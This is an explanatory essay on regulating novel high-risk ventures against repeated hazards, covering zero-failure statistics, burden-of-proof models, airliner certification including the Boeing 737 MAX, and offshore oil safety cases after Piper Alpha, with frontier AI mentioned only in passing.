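# Regulating novel high-risk ventures and routine repeated hazards

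## Repeated hazards, novel ventures and the tools regulators use

Risk regulation is the law and official practice that governments use to limit the dangers of useful activities such as driving, mining, selling medicines and running power stations. Some of these activities have a long record of failures, while others have hardly any. Millions of people drive to work every weekday and some of them crash, so an insurer can calculate a commuter's premium from past claims. An insurer has no such claims for a small aeroplane that a retired engineer has built in his garage and is about to fly for the first time. The engineer may have good reasons to believe that it will fly, but they come from calculation and from other people's aircraft.

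The commute is a *repeated hazard*, a danger from an activity that people repeat in much the same way, often enough to estimate its failure rate from experience. The maiden flight is a *novel venture*, a high-risk activity with few or no comparable earlier trials. Most activities fall between the two. A new model of airliner has never carried passengers, but it relies on the same physics and much of the same equipment as thousands of aircraft that have. An old industry can also become more novel again if it changes its equipment or moves somewhere harsher.

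The economist Frank Knight drew a related distinction in 1921. In *Risk, Courts, and Agencies*, the legal scholars Gillette and Krier (1990) summarise it as the difference between risk, which is measurable, and uncertainty, which is not. They then drop the distinction, as was already common practice, and use "risk" for the harm an event would do multiplied by its probability, which may be somebody's subjective judgement. This is convenient, but it means that a rate drawn from millions of car journeys and an expert's hunch about something nobody has done can enter the same calculation without being distinguished.

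Four questions apply to every case, from airliners and oil platforms to particle colliders and frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). How many comparable trials exist? How large can one failure be? Who must show what before the activity goes ahead? What happened when the regulatory arrangement was tested? A venture with few comparable trials can still have a limited worst case. An aeroplane built in a garage is highly novel, but at worst it can kill its pilot and some people on the ground.

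### What a clean record proves

An activity that has never failed may still have a failure rate above zero. Statisticians call estimating that rate a zero-numerator problem. Surgeons faced it when they began to report long series of endoscopic operations without a death. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* reminded them that a complication missing from a series can still occur in the next patient, and referred them to a 1983 paper by the Canadian statistician Hanley on how high the risk could still be after a series with no complications.

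Suppose each trial has the same chance p of failure, independent of the other trials. The chance of n trials in a row without failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls as p rises. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

After 30 trials without failure the bound is 3/30, or 10%. After 3,000 it is 0.1%. Because the bound falls only in proportion to the number of trials, anyone who wants to claim a failure rate below one in a million from experience alone needs about three million trials without failure. The approximation is inaccurate for small samples, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it only for samples above 30. The exact formula still works for a single trial, where it gives a bound of 95%, so one success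 is consistent with nearly any failure rate.

Drug regulators rely on this "rule of three", which, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, first appeared in the medical literature in 1975. For example, *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to follow 1,250 patients given the painkiller, to meet a regulatory obligation. If none of them had liver trouble, the true rate would lie below 3/1,250, or 2.4 per 1,000, with 95% confidence. But about 16 patients in such a group would probably have liver trouble anyway, so the plan included a comparison group of similar size.

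The bound is an upper limit that is easy to mistake for an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings* warns that it can overstate the frequency of a side effect nobody has seen. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues against using cautious bounds routinely, because they may backfire when used in later decisions. It recommends combining the count with a prior probability based on everything else known about the activity, and being candid about the uncertainty that remains. This is close to the only option for a novel venture. With one or two trials on record, the estimate depends almost entirely on the prior, and therefore on component tests, theory and expert judgement. If the experts disagree, the count is too small to settle the matter.

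Even a large count can mislead. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* suggests asking how thoroughly anyone looked for failures, and for how long. The formula also assumes that p stays the same. A bridge that has carried 3,000 ten-tonne lorries has a good record for ten-tonne lorries, but the first forty-tonne lorry is a different trial with a different p, which the formula cannot estimate from that record. The environmental lawyer Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, makes the same point about complex systems such as nuclear plants and airlines. Operating experience builds up knowledge while the design stays stable, and a significant innovation sets that knowledge back because it changes several paths to failure at once. He adds that a low death toll does not settle whether people are managing a rare catastrophe well, since a few decades may be too short to tell.

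### Who has to prove what

The law has two models for deciding who must produce evidence about a risk, which Huber (1983) describes in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, an article in the magazine *Regulation*. Under *standard-setting*, a firm may operate as it chooses until the regulator shows a harm and orders a change. Under *screening*, the firm may not begin until it has shown that the activity is acceptably safe. His American examples were the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets standards for workplaces, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which screens new drugs and food additives. The two agencies had quite different powers over chemically similar poisons.

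| | Standard-setting | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the process | The agency | The applicant |
| Who pays for information | The agency | The applicant |
| Who carries the burden of proof | The agency must show a significant harm | The applicant must show acceptable safety |
| What delay does | Postpones the firm's costs of compliance | Postpones the applicant's income |
| What happens in doubt | The activity continues | The activity waits |

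The last row matters most. There is often a wide gap between "shown to be dangerous" and "shown to be safe", and everything in it is legal if the regulator must prove danger but forbidden if the company must prove safety. OSHA tried to move towards screening by making employers prove that exposure to a carcinogen was harmless, but in a 1980 case about benzene the Supreme Court ruled that OSHA itself had to demonstrate a significant risk. An FDA official can turn down a food additive without demonstrating such a risk, because it is enough that the additive hasn't been shown to be safe.

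Screening requires the applicant to pay for proving that a product is safe. Huber observed that if the tests for a pesticide cost $20 million and the manufacturer expects to earn $19 million from it, the product never reaches the agency, however safe it is. Screening also favours large projects, because licensing one large power plant costs less than licensing two half its size. But standard-setting statutes usually limit what a rule may cost the industry. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a cotton-dust standard that, by OSHA's estimate, would leave 15% of textile workers with the lung disease byssinosis, because a stricter standard would have threatened the industry as a whole.

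Huber thought Congress was wrong to set standards for old dangers, such as cars, but screen new ones, such as aircraft, because this protected whatever was already in use. He argued that most new products replace something. When the FDA banned acrylonitrile plastic bottles because traces of a carcinogen leached into the drink, it had no legal power to compare them with glass soda bottles, which had been exploding and injuring tens of thousands of Americans a year. Two years after Huber made this argument, Regulation's *Redistributing Risk* (1985) extended it to electricity, where a new power plant replaces output, and danger, from older plants built to looser standards. Huber proposed putting substitutes under one agency and having it compare them.

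Huber rejected the usual defence of the double standard, that less is known about new risks, on the grounds that people in the business lack good information even about hazards as old as asbestos and wood fires. He thought the explanation was political. Cleaning up an old industry costs voters and firms money they can see, while the people who would have gained from a product that never appeared don't know what they have lost. In a later essay, *The Bhopalization of American Tort Law*, he went further and argued that good scientific information about a risk tends to indicate a smaller risk, because new technologies get closer scrutiny and are on average safer.

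This argument refutes the idea that a hazard is understood because it is old, but it is weaker against the point that repeated hazards can be counted. However patchy the science of wood fires may be, insurers know roughly how many houses burn each winter and can use that number to help predict the next winter's fires. No such number exists for an activity nobody has tried. Huber's examples are also mostly products like new sweeteners, which people soon eat millions of times, so that most of their dangers become countable (slow ones such as cancer are an exception). A new sweetener also displaces an older one, whereas a first-of-its-kind experiment may displace nothing, in which case screening it would not entrench an old danger.

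Gillette and Krier sum up Huber's view as "newer is generally safer than older", but they note that "safer" here means fewer expected deaths and illnesses, which is narrower than what the public means by the word. They also doubt that expert agencies deserve the deference that critics in Huber's camp wanted courts to give them. Huber overreached when he answered the objection that some risks are hard to measure. He wrote, "You cannot rationally control what you cannot measure." But the engineer with the home-built aeroplane can limit the risk by making the first flight over an empty field, even though he cannot state his failure rate.

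### Too early to know, too late to act

A regulator who waits to learn more about a new technology may find it harder to control. The British scholar David Collingridge explained this problem in 1980, and Parson restates the argument, now known as Collingridge's dilemma. Early in a technology's life, its effects are too unclear for anyone to know which controls would help. The effects become clear as people deploy the technology, scale it up and arrange their lives around it. By then, firms, workers and customers have a stake in it and resist control.

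Wansley (2016), in *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, argues that American administrative law makes this worse. Before an agency can issue a rule, it must respond to public comments, weigh costs against benefits and be ready to defend the result in court. Each step requires facts that do not yet exist for a new technology, and firms can slow the agency down by flooding it with comments. So agencies put off acting while the industry grows. Wansley's examples are fracking and e-cigarettes. He proposes letting agencies impose a temporary moratorium and run controlled experiments during it, after which they would have to write a rule or lift the ban. This is an attractive way to learn about a technology while it can still be controlled, though he concedes that it may fail for catastrophic risks, where such experiments may be neither feasible nor ethical.

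The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky saw the opposite danger, that of demanding too much knowledge in advance. In *Trial Without Error*, in a letter dated a few days after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, Wildavsky (1979) attacked the rule that nobody may try anything without a guarantee against mistakes. He argued that safety comes from mistakes, because users find the faults in unreliable first models and later models are better. With fewer trials, more errors go uncorrected. Proving that no harm will occur is enormously expensive, he argued, because one hypothetical after another must be ruled out, and only large organisations can afford it. The result is a few big, uniformly run systems that respond badly to unforeseen events.

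He called the alternative resilience, the capacity to overcome difficulties after they occur, and contrasted it with anticipation, the attempt to prevent them. In energy policy, this meant using a variety of energy sources. He would have wanted to limit nuclear power too if it had been about to dominate the industry.

Wildavsky did not want society to rely on resilience alone. He wrote that it should still guard against the "most likely or most dangerous" evils, and the publisher's summary of his book *Searching for Safety* (1988) makes the same exception for large-scale harm. The exception deserves more space than he gave it, because people can learn from an error only if somebody survives it and can try again. Unlike a bad sweetener, a self-spreading organism cannot be withdrawn once it is loose. An activity that could kill everyone would have a spotless record until it did, so its record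 could never contain the warning that trial and error depends on. Wildavsky admitted that the principles for balancing anticipation and resilience were "not so evident", and disputes over a novel venture are often about whether it belongs among the most dangerous evils. His argument is still in use, and the American Enterprise Institute (AEI 2024), a Washington think tank, applied it against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed.

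Parson shows that the dilemma is much more severe in some cases than in others. New technologies often carry well-understood risks, contrary to Collingridge's assumption. A factory may use a new process but still harm its neighbours through smoke, solvents or waste heat, whose behaviour chemists and doctors know well. Parson counts most of the successes in environmental and safety regulation over the preceding forty years as cases like this, with a novel technology but a familiar risk mechanism. A familiar technology can also turn out to cause harm through a previously unknown mechanism. Chlorofluorocarbons were already in large-scale use when chemists discovered in the 1970s that they destroy stratospheric ozone. Parson expects a newly found mechanism of harm to be a better predictor of trouble and delay than a new technology.

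Parson finds two other settings in which regulators have coped. In nuclear power and civil aviation, knowledge is weaker, but a small number of competent operators run the systems and have built redundant safeguards into equipment, training and routine. In scientific research where an extreme outcome is conceivable, such as early genetic engineering or particle colliders, knowledge is weaker still, but funders and a close community of researchers can stop the work. Parson is cautious about calling this last group a success, because the research went ahead without disaster and either sound judgement or luck could explain that equally well.

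Apart from new mechanisms, there are two kinds of hard cases. In the first, the harm depends on how people choose to use a general capability, as with smartphones. In the second, a single name covers a loose group of activities. In 2016, Parson put artificial intelligence in the second group, along with synthetic biology and nanotechnology. He warned that a rule aimed at the name is likely to cover harmless activities and miss harmful ones.

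### Five tools

Standard-setting and screening determine who must prove what, but a regulator must still decide exactly what to require. A domestic gas heater illustrates the main choices.

Under a *prescriptive rule*, the regulator specifies the equipment or procedure. For example, a heater must have a steel flue of a given width. An inspector can check the width with a tape measure. The rule is based on experience with earlier heaters, so it works well for a repeated hazard but may be useless or harmful for a heater that works on a different principle.

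An *outcome-based standard* sets the result and leaves the means to the operator. For example, it may require that carbon monoxide in a room stay below a certain level and let the manufacturer choose how to achieve that. Somebody has to be able to measure the result, which is easy for a gas in a room but hard for a rare disaster. Confirming a limit of one failure in a thousand trials by counting takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, worries more generally that risk regulation works best on problems that are easy to quantify and neglects the rest.

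A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The manufacturer would have to explain why this heater, in this type of house, will not poison or burn the people in it, and support each step of the argument with tests or analysis. The evidence does not have to be a count of past failures, so the method can be used for systems with little history. However, an argument can look complete and still be wrong, as has happened in the offshore oil industry.

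A *precautionary rule* restricts an activity before anyone has shown that it causes harm, because the possible harm is serious and uncertain. For example, a regulator might keep heaters that burn a new fuel out of homes until more is known. Wansley describes the strong version as a ban until the activity is proven safe, and objects that it gives no clear answer when the new technology also removes an old danger. The broader debate over the precautionary principle has run longest in genetic engineering. *Approval regulation*, which is used to screen new drugs, combines precaution with required experiments, and some writers now propose it for frontier AI.

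A *regulatory sandbox* is a supervised, time-limited trial of a new product with real users, within limits agreed with the regulator. The manufacturer might install the new heater in fifty homes for one winter, with alarms in every room and a duty to report each fault. (AI engineers also use "sandbox" for the technical enclosure in which they train or test a model, but "isolated test environment" is a better term for that.) A sandbox provides the comparable trials that a novel product lacks, but even if none of the fifty homes has an accident, the upper bound on the accident rate is still about 6%. The method also depends on the agreed limits being able to contain whatever goes wrong.

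## Airliner certification

Airlines have a long record, unlike the fifty trial heaters. In 1929 there were 51 fatal commercial aeroplane accidents, roughly one for every million miles flown. John Downer calculates in his *Book Review* of Carl Macrae's *Close Calls* that the same rate would mean more than 7,000 fatal crashes a year with modern traffic. The actual rate in the United States is below one fatal accident in 45 million flights, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing 737 MAX* (2024). That figure covers only one country and predates the January 2025 crash at Reagan Airport in Washington, but a rate several times higher would still be very low. The worst case is also limited. One crash can kill several hundred people, but the industry survives and can learn from the wreckage and recordings.

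Despite this record, regulators screen each new airliner before it carries passengers. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design, the production process, each finished aircraft and its maintenance. Approval of the design, called *type certification*, covers every aircraft the manufacturer then builds to that design.

### From severity to probability

Section 25.1309 of the US regulations, the general rule for an airliner's systems, is an outcome-based standard. It requires the manufacturer to show that dangerous failures will be rare enough. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one accepted way to do this, but a manufacturer may propose another.

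Engineers begin with the aircraft's functions, such as steering, braking and showing the pilots their height, and ask what would happen if each one stopped or went wrong. They sort these failures, called "failure conditions", into classes by their effects. The class determines how often, on average, the FAA will allow the condition to occur.

| Class | Typical effect | Upper limit per flight hour |
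|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

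The engineers then work backwards from each serious condition to the combinations of faults that could produce it. Suppose that an aircraft loses its steering only if two pumps fail in the same hour, and that each pump fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the engineers can multiply the two probabilities to get one in 10 billion, which is within the limit. But if both pumps draw power from a single supply that fails once in 10 million hours, the aircraft will lose its steering at least that often, which is a thousand times the rate they calculated. Much of the work is therefore looking for shared causes, such as equipment packed into the same bay.

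With narrow exceptions, the FAA also forbids any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is estimated to be. Manufacturers must eliminate hidden faults where practical, because one could go unnoticed for many flights until a second fault made it deadly. The FAA doesn't use this method for some equipment, such as emergency exits and cabin lighting. Evacuations vary so much that it could not define scenarios for judging failures of this equipment, so it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

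The one-in-a-billion figure comes from Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that all the systems together should cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard to check this was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

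10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the numbers. The figure of one hundred conditions was an assumption, and an aircraft with 300 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, would reach three times the intended total. The FAA does not treat the figures as accident-rate goals, and it says that meeting them is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

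### Why testing cannot confirm the figure

The rule of three implies that showing a failure rate below one per billion flight hours with 95% confidence takes three billion hours without a failure. Ten test aircraft flying day and night would need about 34,000 years to accumulate those hours. An airline fleet of 5,000 aircraft flying eight hours a day accumulates 14.6 million hours a year, so it would need about two centuries to confirm the rate for a single failure condition. The same fleet could confirm the overall limit of one systems accident per 10 million hours after about two years without one, but that evidence would come only after passengers had started flying.

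Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, argue in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that software is no exception, even though it does not wear out. A software fault exists from the start and causes an error when a particular input arrives. Because inputs arrive unpredictably, errors do too. A flight-control program that takes ten inputs a second receives 360,000 in a ten-hour flight. For the chance of failure on that flight to be one in a billion, the chance per input must be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. Such a program would run for an average of about 10 billion hours between failures, so testers with one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies they would expect to wait 114 years, and a single failure would still be poor statistical evidence.

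Butler and Finelli considered two ways around this. One is to extrapolate from how reliability improves as programmers remove bugs. In an experiment they reanalysed, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to less than 0.001 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would reach the required level after removing 23 bugs. But the last bugs cause errors so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

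Engineers can also have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide. If each version fails on one run in a million and the failures are independent, two will fail together on about three runs in a trillion, one for each possible pair. However, programmers working separately can make mistakes that show up on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than independence would predict. Even a test that found no shared errors would not prove that failures are independent. Suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours and that versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and an engineer who then assumed independence would overestimate the system's safety by a factor of hundreds.

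Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept a much weaker requirement or stop claiming to have measured compliance by experiment. Their argument is weaker for programs that rarely receive input. They calculated that a program receiving one input a day could be tested in just over a year if each test took a tenth of a second, but flight controls work nothing like this. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case and that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. But he does not expect it to be practical in every case, and Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the reliability levels that can be justified scientifically "relatively modest". Neither paper justifies the one-in-a-billion figure for a complex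 flight-control program.

The FAA accepts that nobody can test every state of a complex system, so it allows manufacturers to rely on *development assurance*. This means disciplined checks on the requirements, design and code, with more rigour where a malfunction would do more harm. These checks are a sensible way to find mistakes, but they do not produce a failure rate.

### Learning from failures

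If neither tests nor calculations can establish such reliability in advance, the safety record needs another explanation. Downer, who studies technology at the University of Bristol, offers one in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*. To build a system that fails once in 10,000 hours, engineers must anticipate what could happen in 10,000 hours. For each tenfold increase in reliability, they must anticipate rarer events, such as an odd combination of inputs or an unexpected form of corrosion. When the target is one failure in a billion hours, their models are likely to have missed something. Downer calls the resulting crashes "rational accidents" because the engineers had good reasons for their mistaken beliefs.

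In his account, manufacturers closed the gap by investigating failures and close calls over several decades while keeping their basic designs stable. They delayed or gave up new materials and layouts that promised a commercial advantage. Parson pointed out that a significant innovation sets back operating experience, and this restraint preserved it. The National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) similarly describes airliner designers studying the delays, maintenance problems and accidents of earlier models before settling on a new one.

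Fatal crashes are now too rare for the industry to learn much from them alone, so airlines also study near misses, the subject of Macrae's book. Because people are reluctant to report their own mistakes, pilots, controllers and mechanics in the United States can send confidential accounts to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons and has no power to punish them. But reports help only if somebody acts on them. The New Atlantis article *If the Reagan Airport crash was “waiting to happen,” why didn’t anyone stop it?* argues that aviation often ignores warnings that a particular disaster is only a matter of time.

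Regulators also depend on engineers who know the aircraft closely. Downer (2009), in *Watching the Watchmaker*, gives the example of a test in which engineers fire birds from a cannon into a running engine. The FAA specifies a speed of 200 knots, but the pilots' association has questioned this choice because aircraft may fly at 250 knots at low altitude. The FAA replies that the slower bird puts more stress on the fan blade. Even this simple test depends on contested judgement, so certifying a whole aircraft involves a great deal of it.

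The FAA deputises experienced employees of the manufacturers to do much of the checking. In 1980 there were about three of these designees for each member of the FAA's own certification staff, and by 1992 there were about 11. The FAA delegated an estimated 75 to 95% of the test plans for the Boeing 747-400's advanced computer systems. Downer concludes that the FAA mostly judges whether the people who build aircraft deserve its trust, because it cannot judge the aircraft directly.

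Downer's explanation fits the arithmetic better than the idea that certification proves safety in advance. But it is hard to test, because manufacturers improved their calculations and learned from accidents at the same time, and no comparable industry did only one of these. The record does support the claim that systems seldom cause crashes. Investigators identified the causes of 120 major accidents under the FAA's oversight between 1982 and 1991 and traced only 12.5% to the aircraft's design or systems, close to the 10% share that the British had assumed for Concorde.

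If certification relies so heavily on experience with earlier aircraft, somebody must decide how far a new model can depart from them before that experience stops applying. Downer notes that regulators can demand more scrutiny of a "new" design than of a "light modification", but cannot define the difference exactly.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In 2011 Boeing was planning a new airliner to replace the 737, a design from the 1960s. Under pressure from Airbus, it fitted larger engines to the 737 instead. US rules let a manufacturer certify such a derivative as a change to an existing type, so that parts the change does not affect can continue to meet older requirements. This is reasonable when the unchanged parts have flown safely millions of times, but it also gives the manufacturer a strong reason to present a change as small.

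The new engines changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high, so Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the tail to push the nose down. The tail and the sensors were familiar, but this version of MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly based on a single sensor's reading. Most pilots did not know MCAS existed.

Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major because it assumed the crew would quickly recognise and correct the problem. Regulations allow a major condition to occur about once in 100,000 flight hours and to result from a single failure. If Boeing had classed the condition as catastrophic, MCAS could not have relied on one sensor.

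Nobody could quantify the assumption about pilots, and the FAA still does not consider it feasible to put a probability on crew error. If the crew can recognise the warning signs and the workload is not excessive, safety analysts may assume that the crew will respond correctly. A single optimistic judgement about the crew can therefore move a deadly failure into a class where the maximum allowed probability is ten thousand times higher.

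In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS. The FAA reminded pilots of the procedure for stopping unwanted movements of the tail and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing revised the software. In December it estimated that, without a fix, the worldwide fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, or roughly one every two or three years for several decades. The FAA relied on the reminder to limit the risk until the new software was ready, but in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing another 157 people.

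President Trump grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, and it stayed grounded for 21 months. Sterman and Quinn (2023), in *Boeing's 737 MAX 8 Disasters*, quote official criticism of the FAA's guidance, of gaps in communication and of processes that did not ensure its personnel were independent enough. This is the weakness of the delegation that Downer described. Company engineers may be the only people who understand a new system well enough to assess it, but they work for the firm that wants it approved.

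Downer attributes the MAX crashes to avoidable design shortcomings, so they do not fit his idea of a rational accident. Even without a billion hours of experience, engineers could have asked what would happen if one sensor failed. Treating the aircraft as a modest variation on a proven type made that question easier to overlook.

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. In August 2024 the FAA issued guidance to carry out one of the Act's provisions, asking manufacturers to document technical details, failure modes and pilots' response times clearly. A manufacturer that relies on the crew should verify that the warnings appear and that pilots will recognise them and can act in time. These steps address the assumption behind MCAS, but the guidance is voluntary. The FAA still assesses modifications case by case, and the result may be a simple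 statement that the existing safety analysis applies to the changed system.

How well a service record predicts safety also depends on whether the manufacturer keeps working as carefully as it did before. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight, apparently because bolts were missing. Nobody died, partly because the seats beside it were empty. Downer found this failure more ominous than a subtle design flaw, since checking bolts is among the easiest parts of building a reliable aircraft. He warned against drawing large conclusions from a small sample, but thought the incident supported reports of a decline in Boeing's engineering culture.

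European regulators plan to extend the one-in-a-billion limit to some electric vertical-takeoff aircraft that carry passengers over cities, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. Manufacturers will have to show compliance without the decades of airline service that makers of conventional airliners can use as evidence.

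## Offshore oil after Piper Alpha and Macondo

Oil platforms are less alike than airliners. Engineers design each one for a particular field and modify it over several decades, so one platform's safety record is only a rough guide to another's risks. Small failures are still common enough to count. In *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp report 4,294 oil and gas leaks in British waters between 1992 and 2012. Disasters are much rarer, but one can kill most of the people on a platform, and an uncontrolled well can pollute the sea for months.

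### Piper Alpha

On the evening of 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, a platform north-east of Aberdeen, started a pump without knowing that an earlier shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas condensate leaked and exploded. The walls between the platform's modules could resist fire but not a blast, because engineers had designed the platform for oil and added gas processing later. Two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil towards the fire, and then large gas pipelines burst. The disaster killed 167 people, many of whom died from smoke in the living quarters while waiting for rescue.

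Britain already had detailed offshore safety rules, which it began writing after the drilling rig Sea Gem collapsed in 1965, killing 13 workers. Acheampong and colleagues trace the rules to licence clauses drawn up for onshore drilling in the 1930s, and say the rules encouraged a compliance mentality. A company that had met every requirement had little reason to ask what else could go wrong on its own platform.

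Before the disaster, Department of Energy inspectors visited Piper Alpha regularly and found deficiencies, some of which led to successful prosecutions of its operator, Occidental. But as the government told Parliament (Hansard, 1990), the inspection system put too little emphasis on how Occidental managed safety. An inspector with a list of required equipment can check that a valve is present on the day of the visit, but is unlikely to find out whether the day shift tells the night shift when it removes the valve.

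Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry into Piper Alpha, made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. They included moving responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), and requiring a safety case for every installation.

### How a safety case works

The company that runs a fixed platform or owns a mobile drilling rig must write its safety case. It may hire consultants, but it remains responsible for the argument. Since the end of November 1995, it has been illegal to operate an installation without a safety case that HSE has accepted. In Huber's terms, this is screening applied to one installation at a time.

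The safety case has to support two main claims. The first is that the company's management system is good enough to keep it within the law. *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015) extend this claim to the company's dealings with contractors. The second is that the company has identified the hazards that could cause a major accident and reduced the risk to people as far as is reasonably practicable.

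For a gas leak, analysts estimate how often each type of valve or pipe leaks, how likely the gas is to ignite, where the fire would spread and how long people could survive in the refuge. They use HSE's records of leaks and equipment to calculate failure rates for the first step, but the later steps depend more on models and judgement. A safety case can therefore use records of small failures to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened on that platform, but the estimate is only as reliable as the steps connecting a leak to a disaster.

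HSE's specialists then challenge the argument. They discuss most concerns informally and put serious ones in writing. *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (HSE, 1995) counted 13 objections that companies had to resolve before acceptance and 575 that might have prevented it. In a sample of the written objections, almost 45% concerned engineering, 40% hazard analysis and 15% management. Some companies had to install new equipment or protect escape routes better against fire. Companies had resolved most of the serious objections by the end of March 1995.

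After the regulator accepts a safety case, the company must still update it when its equipment, operations or knowledge change, and inspectors go offshore to compare the document with the platform. In 2021 they gave 332 scores on topics such as maintenance and evacuation, and 26% of the scores were poor or worse, according to HSE's *Offshore Statistics & Regulatory Activity Report 2021* (2022).

### As low as reasonably practicable

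The legal test for how far to reduce a risk is older than the offshore industry. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* traces it to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment against the National Coal Board. The owner of a dangerous workplace must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a precaution only by showing that these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE abbreviates the standard, "as low as reasonably practicable", to ALARP.

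HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* works through an example for a chemical plant, and the same method applies offshore. Suppose that an explosion would kill 20 people and that analysts expect one every 100,000 years. The plant will run for 25 years. At the 2003 value of £1,336,800 for each death prevented, eliminating the explosion is worth:

20 × £1,336,800 × 1/100,000 × 25 = £6,684.

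The explosion would also injure 340 people, and preventing those injuries brings the total benefit to £9,283. The company may refuse to remove the risk only if the cost is *grossly* disproportionate to that benefit. HSE therefore multiplies the benefit by a "disproportion factor", which in this example is unlikely to exceed 10. The company might have to spend up to about £93,000, and it must justify using a smaller factor.

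The disproportion factor rises with the risk. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a guide for inspectors, suggests a factor of 1 or 2 for risks that are almost negligible and at least 10 for risks that are almost intolerable. A company cannot cite cost as a reason to ignore established good practice, and no calculation can justify an intolerable risk. If several precautions are reasonably practicable, the company must adopt all of them.

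The guide warns that an estimate of accident frequency may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If the plant would really explode once in 10,000 years, the spending limit rises from £93,000 to about £930,000, and a precaution the company had properly rejected becomes compulsory. For a novel venture, experience may never narrow that range, and HSE tells inspectors to expect caution in such cases. When the uncertainty is large or the worst case could kill many people, a company should adopt any measure that seems reasonable at first sight.

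### Evidence from the North Sea

HSE's 1995 evaluation compared the risks on 13 installations before and after the improvements listed in their safety cases. Expected deaths fell by about 70%, from 4 a year to 1.19. However, these were the companies' own modelled figures, and some of the work was still only planned. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction, so the regime may have been most useful for finding badly protected installations, and newer platforms may have gained less.

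The evaluation also included interviews at 21 companies, nine of which said that the regulations had directly influenced their safety management. Most of the others gave more credit to Cullen's report. Companies had begun to improve their platforms before the regulations existed, partly because a 1989 rule required emergency valves on pipelines. HSE acknowledged that it could not separate these effects. Complying with the safety case rules had cost the industry an estimated £1.2 to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995.

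Acheampong and colleagues modelled actual rather than predicted leaks per installation from 1995 to 2011. After adjusting for age, location, water depth and type of installation, they found a fall of 3.2 to 3.6% a year, or a little over 40% across the period. The paper gives a total of 21%, apparently by treating a fall of 0.21 leaks as a percentage. The study has no data from before the safety case regime and no comparison group, so it cannot show that the regime caused the fall. When the researchers added the oil price to the model, the downward trend was no longer statistically significant.

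Two other HSE efforts could each have produced some of the improvement. From 2001/02, HSE set targets for reducing the more serious leaks, according to its *Offshore hydrocarbon releases 2001-2008*. Risktec's *Deepwater aftermath* also describes a dedicated HSE programme against leaks between 2000 and 2004.

More recent figures are mixed. Major leaks fell from eight in 2012 to one in 2021, but output fell too, and the number of leaks for each million barrels of daily production was 67 in both years. Excluding helicopter flights, four workers died in offshore accidents over the decade. A helicopter crash off Shetland in 2013 killed another four people. HSE warned the industry in 2018 that its safety performance was stagnating, according to HSE's *Process safety leadership findings of Energy Division inspection programme* (2025). Provisional data in HSE's *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release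 Report 2026* (2026) include one major leak between January and March, of hydraulic oil on Piper B, the platform that replaced Piper Alpha.

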